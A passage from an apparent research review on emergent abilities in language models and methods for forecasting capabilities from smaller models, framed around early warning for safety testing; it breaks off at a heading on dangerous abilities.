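Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. By that measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

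They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. The result from the larger test matters most for early warning because it shows that the ability was already detectable in models that had seemed to lack it.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger test on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from about 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues described the match between their formula and the data as "qualitative", without error bounds or statistical tests. A logarithmic scale does hide how much more useful, or dangerous, the model has become, but it is a sensible way to find a trend that one could extrapolate.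 A more basic weakness is that the data cover only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which is too few to establish how smooth the curve is.

The critique's second line of evidence came from BIG-Bench, where at most five of the 39 preferred scoring rules ever produced a possible jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues used Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, the number was four, and two rules accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One was exact string match, which requires the whole output to match the target. The other was multiple choice grade, which gives one point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise.

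That 92% would mean less if most tasks used those two rules anyway, because most jumps would then appear under them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under the other rules. They also suspected that chance played a part. At least 220 tasks, about 40 rules and about 10 model families make close to 90,000 combinations, and some will contain a jump by luck.

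Berti and colleagues object to the cutoff as well. The survey of scoring rules used an emergence score, which divides the total improvement across model sizes by the median improvement from one size to the next. They say the critique counted only scores above 100 as emergent, and they would accept anything above 20. Their example is a series of models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median improvement is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below even their looser cutoff, so the example is really an argument against using this formula on short series.

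Because LaMDA's outputs were public, Schaeffer and colleagues could change the scoring rule directly. When they replaced multiple choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues say this comparison covered three tasks, one of which had shown no jump under the original rule.

Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose, in image models where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps from networks that recognised handwritten characters or digits, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

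These experiments show that a harsh scoring rule can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they did not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and claimed only that some of the reported ones appeared to be mirages. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further than the paper supports, suggesting that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed".

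### When only complete success counts

In an appendix, the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation replied to the critique by arguing that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about. For example, people care how often a self-driving car crashes and whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong.

Many dangerous tasks succeed only if every step does. An intruder who completes 27 of the 30 steps needed to reach a database has not reached it. If a model's reliability per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of completing the intrusion rises from 4% to 74%. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation accounts for this jump, since the underlying skill improved smoothly, but the jump is still harmful to the owner of the database.

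How abrupt the change is depends on two assumptions in the formula. One is that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is false. Suppose a model knows the whole method for 70% of questions and gets every step wrong on the others. Its average success per step is again 0.70, but it completes 70% of the answers instead of the 0.002% expected if errors were independent. A tester cannot distinguish these two kinds of model from the average per step alone.

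The other assumption is that a mistake is final. If the model in the first row of the table could recognise a failed step and retry it, up to three attempts in all, its success rate per step would rise from 0.70 to 0.973, and its chance of completing all 30 steps from 0.002% to 44%. A tool that reports errors clearly might be enough to allow this, with no change to the model's parameters, so a sharp rise in ability can come after training has ended.

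Complete success can also be too strict a measure of danger. A model that gets 27 of 30 steps right could be very useful to a person who can do the other three. Harm might then begin while the model still scores close to zero when tested alone. Complete success is the right measure for a model acting by itself, but it gives a late warning of what a model and a skilled criminal could do together.

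### Finding the right smooth measure

Another argument in the white paper's appendix is that even if some smooth measure would predict the ability, researchers might not know beforehand which measure to use. For example, a wrong answer in mathematics could be judged closer to the truth when the number is nearly right, or when the model made only one mistake in its working.

Berti and colleagues give the example of adding 4237 and 5487, which makes 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, while a model that answers 9699 has three wrong digits but is off by only 25. The first model scores better if we count wrong digits, and the second scores better if we measure the distance from the correct sum. Before a larger model exists, researchers have no way to tell which of these measures to extrapolate to predict how well it will add.

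Wei and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for hidden progress in LaMDA. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell with model size even while accuracy stayed at chance. That alone would support the critique, but on the three tasks that were multiple choice, the loss on the wrong answers fell too. They attributed this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities, which lowers the average loss for every option. The losses on right and wrong answers diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. Someone who tracked only the loss on the correct answer would have seen steady progress that had little to do with choosing correctly.

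Even a scoring rule that gives partial credit can penalize small errors heavily. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with rules that give partial credit for similar wording, and the jumps remained. They took this as evidence that measurement alone did not cause them. However, one of the rules was BLEU, which compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and multiplies the results. If no run of four words matches, the score is zero however good the rest is. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and a version of ROUGE, another of the rules, fall steeply when the error rate rises slightly. This weakens the evidence from partial credit. It also weakens the case for treating a jump in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, as a sign of real discontinuity, as Berti and colleagues do.

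### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give better evidence of a real threshold. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks, which gave them dozens of points per model, compared with only a handful per model family in the earlier graphs.

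In one study, scores from three models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss instead of model size. A small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large one trained briefly if both had reached the same loss.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of every size stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Another 28 models, none larger than 6 billion parameters or trained on more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four. Du and colleagues summarised the pattern as

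$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *L* is the training loss, *η* is the threshold and *f* increases as the loss falls. They proposed defining an emergent ability in these terms, as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss.

To check whether the scoring rule caused the sudden improvement, the researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One of them, the probability the model gave to the correct option, also began to improve only below the threshold.

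The other was the Brier score, where lower is better, and it did improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues explained why this was misleading. With four options, a model that always assigns 25% to each has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that starts out confident in wrong answers can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. This also casts doubt on the earlier LaMDA result, because a smooth Brier curve might reflect the same loss of false confidence.

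Compounding errors cannot easily explain the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval, where each answer is a single letter. They might explain the threshold on the mathematics problems, because Du and colleagues scored those only by exact match.

Another explanation for the MMLU result is that the models were learning the format. A model may be able to answer a history question before it learns to reply with the letter of an option. In that case, the knowledge grew earlier and the test failed to detect it. But Du and colleagues found that performance on RACE, a reading test with a very similar format, improved from the start, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. They suspected that RACE improved sooner because it is easier, since it supplies the passage that contains the answer.

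A benchmark's average score can also stay flat while performance on its questions changes. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* groups questions by difficulty and reports that, as models grow, performance on hard questions first gets worse and then better. On easy questions, it first gets better, then worse, and then improves steadily. The two trends cancel out for a while, so the overall score stalls, then rises sharply once performance on the easy questions recovers.

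Berti and colleagues describe another threshold that no scoring rule could have created. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models on the mixture. When the share of biographies was below a critical level, a model memorised almost none of them, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. Model size had a critical level too. Both thresholds were visible in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure. The experiment used artificial facts, but it suggests that a modest change in the training data could lead a model to memorise many facts that earlier models had seen but not retained.

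Du and colleagues found that scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. This is fairly good news for anyone who tests checkpoints, because the first rise above chance would come well before mastery. It doesn't help someone who has only models above the threshold, because their flat scores don't show where the rise will begin. Other developers also can't apply the 2.2 figure to their own models unless they measure loss in the same way.

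### Identical recipes, different results

A number called a seed sets a model's random starting parameters and usually the order of its training data. Because large runs are expensive, researchers normally train one model of each size, so a graph of scores against size cannot show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured this in models small enough to train hundreds of times. For one experiment, they taught small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, identical except for the random seed.

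At many sizes, some models had learned a method of addition that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between. For both addition and a counting task, the researchers could therefore make improvement with size look smooth or sudden by choosing different random seeds. For addition, the share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

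Models also needed a real minimum depth, because those with only one layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. Models above that minimum could succeed well before they were likely to.

To rule out an effect of scoring, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The two groups remained. This contradicts both the stronger version of the critique, in which a suitable measure always reveals smooth progress, and the idea that an ability appears at one fixed size.

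The researchers then ran a more realistic experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models. They took the version with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its final attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models could not produce a valid answer. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. The models' losses on the continued training text formed a single smooth cluster, so the loss did not reveal the split on MMLU.

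This experiment provides only limited evidence about frontier training runs. The models were small, the researchers randomised only part of each one, and much of the difference between the two groups came from whether a model had learned the answer format. Nobody can train a frontier model 80 times to measure how much luck matters at that scale.

If luck does matter there, small trial models become less informative. Suppose that models of a certain size have a 30% chance of learning a dangerous skill. A developer has a 70% chance of not seeing the skill after training one such model, and still a 34% chance after training three. Developers also could not safely assume that a second model trained with the same recipe had the same abilities as the first.

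Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found no sharp transitions on any of 12 benchmarks when they analysed thousands of public models together. This is compatible with the results on seeds, because if each family of models jumps at a different size, the average over many families rises gradually. Their finding helps describe the field as a whole, but a developer training one model needs to know whether that model will change suddenly.

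### Disagreement about the word

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think both sides use the word "emergence" too loosely. They distinguish three claims that researchers make with it: that scores rise sharply with scale, that a model can do something nobody trained it to do, and that a model has built an internal representation of the world.

In the science of complex systems, "emergence" has a stricter meaning. A system has an emergent property when its parts organise in such a way that a new and much simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without following individual molecules. Emergence in this sense can be gradual, and performance can also jump without it. Krakauer and colleagues compare some jumps to a computer program that starts working when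 someone adds the last missing piece.

Schaeffer and colleagues discussed a related hypothesis, that language consists of many separate skills which models acquire one by one, and that a model can do a task only once it has every skill the task requires. A sudden jump in ability that happened this way would be real in the sense that matters for safety, whether or not it counts as emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where researchers can identify the new internal mechanism. Their examples include a model trained only on legal moves in Othello, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board. They consider even this example unproven, since another study found that the picture might be a large collection of rules of thumb. They also say that nobody has conclusively verified the usual assumptions behind claims of emergence, including that the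 ability is new, that it does not rest on memorised examples and that simpler models lack it.

Their definition is clearer than the usual one, but it sorts cases by a feature that matters little to a safety tester. A model that suddenly becomes able to break into networks is dangerous whether it has found an elegant internal method or memorised a thousand tricks. Requiring a mechanism could still be useful, because if researchers could recognise the parts of a skill inside a model, they might notice that most of them were in place before any test score moved. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have so far identified such mechanisms for only a handful of abilities.

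### Using a hidden trend as a warning

Critics have shown that some reported jumps came from harsh scoring, small tests and wide gaps between models, but some thresholds remain when researchers remove those causes. In practice, safety testers can use a smooth hidden trend as a warning only if they know what to measure and can measure it finely enough.

Detecting small improvements depends partly on asking enough questions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about three divided by the success rate in questions. In the example with 30 steps, that means about 70 questions for a model with a success rate of 0.90 per step. For a model at 0.70, it means about 133,000, which might be practical for automatically marked sums but not for simulated break-ins that each take hours. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* uses this kind of large-scale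 testing and reports that small models improve consistently in ways that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect.

Testers need far fewer questions if they score each step. With 200 questions of 30 steps each, they have 6,000 steps to mark, enough to measure a success rate of 0.70 to within about 1.2 percentage points if the steps are independent. The same 200 questions that gave a score of zero would now show that the model gets about 70% of the steps right. Several methods for forecasting abilities from weaker models are based on this kind of scoring.

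Even a precise measurement of a model's success rate per step leaves a wide range of possible outcomes, because small errors in that rate compound over a long task. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes 21% of 30-step tasks, and at 97% it completes 40%. A forecast that is off by two percentage points per step is therefore off by a factor of almost two in the share of tasks completed.

Step-by-step scoring also requires the tester to know the steps. After a model fails at step 4, the tester has to supply the correct result before testing step 5. This works for long addition because there is a standard method. A break-in has many possible routes, so a capable model may fail several of the tester's listed steps and still get in by a route that isn't on the list.

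## Forecasting an ability from weaker models

A developer planning a large training run can usually forecast its loss to within a few per cent. Forecasting the model's score on a particular test is harder, because weak models may score no better than chance even while their loss falls. Most methods therefore forecast a quantity that changes smoothly even in weak models, then convert it into a score.

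### The two-stage method

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to predict the scores of two open models from the OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same design and data mixture. The ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four amounts of training text for each size. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models together.

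The first stage predicts the loss on the task. For each question, the researchers measured the model's total loss on the text of the correct answer and divided it by the answer's length. The average over all questions is the task loss. They then fitted a curve to the small models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from the fit. Size and data have separate terms because two models trained with the same compute can have different losses.

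The second stage converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which is flat while models guess, then steep, then flat again near a perfect score:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

A half-trained model has a loss and an accuracy too, so the researchers could fit this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder.

For the MMLU exam questions, the first formula was 38.07/*N*^0.23 + 100.09/*D*^0.24 + 0.45. For the smaller target model, the three terms are 0.21, 0.09 and 0.45, which add up to a task loss of about 0.75. The second formula converts this loss to an accuracy of about 52%, while the model scored about 49%. The study's own forecast missed by only 0.6 points because it used the unrounded coefficients. Rounding them to two decimal places changes the forecast by about two points.

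The researchers made the same kind of forecast for eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | How a described scene continues | 1.2 | 2.1 |
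| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points of the real scores on the first four benchmarks, but they were off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. The largest errors were on the two ARC benchmarks, and all of them were underestimates. The first stage predicted too high a loss, so the real models scored about 10 points higher than forecast. If the benchmarks had measured a dangerous ability, underestimating it would have been the harmful kind of error.

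A developer can partly tell in advance which forecasts to trust by checking how much a weaker model's task loss fluctuates late in training. Bhagia and colleagues measured this fluctuation over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. On the four steadiest benchmarks, the forecasts for the smaller target were all within 2% of the true score. On six noisier ones, including two that the researchers had left out of the main study because of noise, the error ranged from 1.8% to 16.9%, so a noisy loss gave little idea of how wrong the forecast would be.

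Accuracy also depends on how much less compute the ladder uses than the target. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the smaller target's compute, instead of 3.2%, the error on MMLU rose from about 1% of the score to about 12%. The full ladder still forecast three of the steadier benchmarks to within 3 points for a much larger model with 32 billion parameters.

### When the small models only guess

In all these forecasts, the researchers calculated the model's loss on each answer option separately, without showing the options together, and took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. They chose this format because it gives a useful signal even in small models.

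They also tried the more familiar format, in which the model reads all the options and replies with a letter. The ladder models did no better than chance, so the second stage had nothing to fit. The target models also started at chance, then improved abruptly. The smaller target improved around step 70,000 of 928,000, and the larger one around step 20,000 of 596,000. Each model's jump came at the same step on every benchmark, which suggests that the models were learning how to answer with a letter rather than learning the subjects.

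The researchers could use the ladder to forecast how an ability would grow, but not when it would appear. They could predict the final MMLU score to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the target models after the jump. By then, training had used a quarter of the larger target's compute and half of the smaller one's.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, question whether the detour through loss helps at all, since an error in the first stage carries over into the second. The researchers, at Apple, predicted accuracy directly from compute:

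$$-\ln(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The formula has the same form as the one used to argue that sudden jumps in ability are a mirage.

They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the smaller runs, and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting accuracy in one step and got worse results, but their one-step formula had seven adjustable numbers and this one has two, so the choice of formula may matter more than the number of steps.

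Neither approach solves the problem of forecasting an ability that has not yet appeared. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy to fit.

### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Accurate forecasts on eight or twelve chosen benchmarks do not show how often forecasting works in general. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate with a simple curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

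The 39% figure depends on what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and counted a sharp S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. The second stage of the ladder method uses an S-shaped curve, so it might handle some of the tasks they rejected. They describe scaling laws as unreliable under current practice and leave open whether better methods could fix this.

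Their other finding is harder to work around. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three followed different trends in the two sets of results. On CommonsenseQA, one group's models improved steadily while the other's rose and fell. The groups had used different model designs and given the models different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, but only because its models were too similar in loss. A trend appeared in the other group's results, which covered a wider range of loss.

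A developer therefore cannot assume that a reliable curve from a published study holds for its own models. It has to recheck the curve whenever it changes the test or the training recipe.

### Why the wrong answers matter

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. A model's score depends on the probability it assigns to the correct answer compared with the wrong ones, but forecasts usually track only the probability of the correct answer.

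An invented question with three options shows the problem. Each middle column of the table gives the probability that a model would write that exact answer, out of everything it could write.

| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Correct answer's share of the three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 40% | Right |
| Medium | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 40% | Wrong |
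| Large | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 50% | Right |

The medium model gets the question wrong because it gives wrong answer A a higher probability than the correct answer. The small model chooses the correct answer, although both models give that answer the same 40% share. The probability of the correct answer doubles from each model to the next, so a forecast based on that alone would have predicted steady improvement.

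The researchers tested how much this matters in practice on five model families and a dozen well-known benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly models' results correlated with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. It fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

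Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the trend. Critics of emergent abilities had found that some jumps disappear under the Brier score, but it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. In the invented example, the Brier score gets worse from the small model to the medium one and then improves. A smooth scoring rule can therefore remove a jump without making the score easier to forecast.

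Testing more questions doesn't necessarily help either. A shift in probability from one wrong answer to another changes the result only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so there is no reason for these effects to cancel out over thousands of questions, as random errors would. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that wrong answers usually become more probable along with the correct one, which offers some hope of forecasting them. But at any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

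In the ladder study, Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version of this idea, replacing the loss on the correct answer with a measure that also included the wrong answers. The new measure predicted accuracy better when its true value was known, but the complete forecasts became worse, and the error on MMLU rose from under 1 point to about 10. The measure differed little between weak and strong models. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%, so a tiny error in the first stage could ruin the forecast. Quantities that are easy to forecast leave out something that affects the score, and including it makes them hard to forecast precisely enough.

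### Bringing the jump forward

All the methods so far need models that already do better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when an ability would appear, using only models that lacked it. They had noticed that weak models fine-tuned on a task began to succeed at a higher loss, and so with less pretraining, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples made the improvement begin earlier.

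They described each task with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, and *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Du and colleagues described the threshold in their experiments in nearly the same way. The aim is to find *E* for ordinary prompted models before any of them has reached it.

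The researchers took checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model from different points in its training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of data, often only a few hundred examples, and located the bend for each amount. They then fitted a curve showing how the bend moved as the amount of data shrank, and extended it down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt. They checked the forecast against larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which did learn the tasks.

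On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true value, the researchers' standard for success. A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms. The researchers then repeated the forecast with weaker and weaker checkpoints to see how early it would have worked.

| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
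| GSM8K school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The "up to 4x" prediction range in the paper's summary refers to these ratios. For MMLU, the strongest model used in the forecast took about 10²² operations to train, and the first model to do better than guessing took four to five times as many. The method predicts where improvement begins but not the eventual score.

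How useful these forecasts are depends on when the developer makes them. If an ability will appear at the end of a 20-week run that uses compute at a steady rate, a forecast that works up to 4.3 times the compute used so far could give warning in week 5, and one that works up to 1.9 times could do so in week 11. Either would leave time to prepare. The same forecasts may not reach from one generation of models to the next. GPT-3's largest version used about 14 times as much compute as the next largest, so even the best of these forecasts would have required a model between the two, which did not exist.

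The standard of 0.1 nats can also allow large errors in the predicted model size. Every size of Meta's Llama 2 almost always failed APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The researchers predicted that a version with about 325 billion parameters would start to succeed, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest real version had 70 billion. They estimated that the loss at 70 billion parameters differs from the loss at 325 billion by only 0.15 nats, so at that scale an error of 0.1 nats could put the required size off by a factor of two or three. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta did not build the larger model on the same data.

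Snell and colleagues compare their result with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score. That forecast used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4, but it covered only problems that the small models could sometimes solve. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to forecast an ability before it first appears.

Their results also affect when a developer should consider an ability to have arrived. If fine-tuning makes a weaker model succeed, anyone who has the model's parameters can do the same. For an open-weight or stolen model, waiting until an ordinary prompt works is therefore too late for a warning. The researchers don't know why fine-tuning has this effect, including whether it brings out something already present in the model or speeds up learning that would have come later.

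### Forecasting from the run itself

A developer that has already started training a model can use its results so far to forecast its later scores. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this, instead of choosing a formula by hand. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

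The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves fitted separately to each task had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. The network also worked on types of model it had not seen, including one with a different architecture, where the fitted curves did much worse. Each of its forecasts came with a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and the range did so 77.6% of the time.

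An average error of 2 points is less impressive when scores hardly vary. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, but predicting the average score for every model gave an error of only 3.9 points. Most of the models were small and probably learned little that MMLU could measure. On HellaSwag, where scores varied more, the network reduced the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. These results are therefore good evidence that a run's early scores help predict its later ones, but much weaker evidence that the network could predict a jump in scores.

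Another approach is to look inside the model for the parts of an ability before the ability works. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this with a simple skill called induction. If a text contains an unusual pair of words and the first of them appears again later, a model with this skill predicts that the second will follow. Language models usually learn this abruptly. Earlier research had found that another mechanism, which lets a model look back at the previous token, tends to form first.

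Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with identical settings but different random seeds. Each had only two layers and learned an artificial language. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the earlier mechanism gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training. The training loss ranked the runs just as accurately, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the skill as it appeared.

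A warning signal must also avoid false alarms, but few studies of early warning test for them. Howe built 15 models that could never learn the skill, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers, and the signal produced no false alarms on any of them. He then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on 20 new runs with changed settings or a new language, and 19 of the forecasts were correct to within 150 steps.

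He then tried to break the rule, and it failed in two ways. In a language where looking back one token was useful in itself, the mechanism formed in all ten models that could not learn induction, so the signal gave ten false alarms. He removed these by also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the length of the warning. He therefore replaced the fixed number of steps with a ratio, in which the skill arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appears. The ratio passed a further test on five new runs.

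The method shows what a tested warning signal would look like, but Howe acknowledges several limits. The experiments cover one skill in very small models, and researchers know of no early internal mechanism that would signal most of the abilities that worry them, such as breaking into networks. A frontier developer also trains each model only once, so it has no other copies on which to calibrate the alarm and no models built to lack the ability.

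### Forecasts from many developers' models

Outside researchers cannot train ladders of smaller models for a company's models, and they often don't know how much compute the company used. But they can look for trends across the hundreds of models that different developers have released.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 open-weight models, most of which had been post-trained. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a "capability boundary", a score that 98% of the models would not exceed. The boundary is meant to show how well a given base model can perform after good post-training. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, for example, it was 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

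They then checked whether a boundary fitted to one period also held for models released in the next few months. It mostly held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the boundary at the same level of compute. Base models were already close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, so post-training made the most difference on those two.

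Two features of the study limit its use for early warning. Only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the boundary, so an error of 2 percentage points could mean that twice as many did. The researchers also compared the two periods only within the range of compute that both covered, so they tested whether the boundary holds over time but not whether it holds for a model larger than any before it.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six approaches to forecasting the best score at a given time for agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools. They tested the approaches on 38 existing models, hiding the later ones from the forecasts. The best approach predicted a general measure of ability from a model's release date, then converted that measure into a benchmark score. Its typical error was about 8 points.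 Release date probably worked well because it reflects both growing compute and better methods.

For the real forecasts, the researchers used a slightly less accurate version that needed only public information. It measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. In February 2025, the researchers forecast the scores that the best agents would reach by January 2026.

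| Benchmark | Task | Simple setup | Best available setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering, where a human expert scores 1 | 0.73 | No forecast |

The two columns differ in elicitation. In the simple setup, the model had a few basic tools and a limit of 50 messages. The best setups used more computation and instructions written for the benchmark. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a simple setup solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems, while the best public one solved 62%. Better software around the same model therefore raised the score by more than the gain forecast from new models in a simple setup by January 2026.

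This also makes the forecasts hard to check fairly. A company's published score usually comes from its own setup, so comparing it with the 54% would make the forecast look too cautious even if it predicted the underlying model's ability exactly. The forecast for the best setups has the opposite weakness, because it mixes results from many methods and assumes that people will keep improving them at the same pace.

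The researchers expected their estimates to be too low if developers found ways to use more computation while a model works on a task, as OpenAI had begun to do with its o1 model. Their ranges for when agents would reach a given level were also wide. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, the central estimate was December 2026 and the 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Someone deciding when to have safeguards ready would have to plan for the early end of that range.

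### Dangerous abilities

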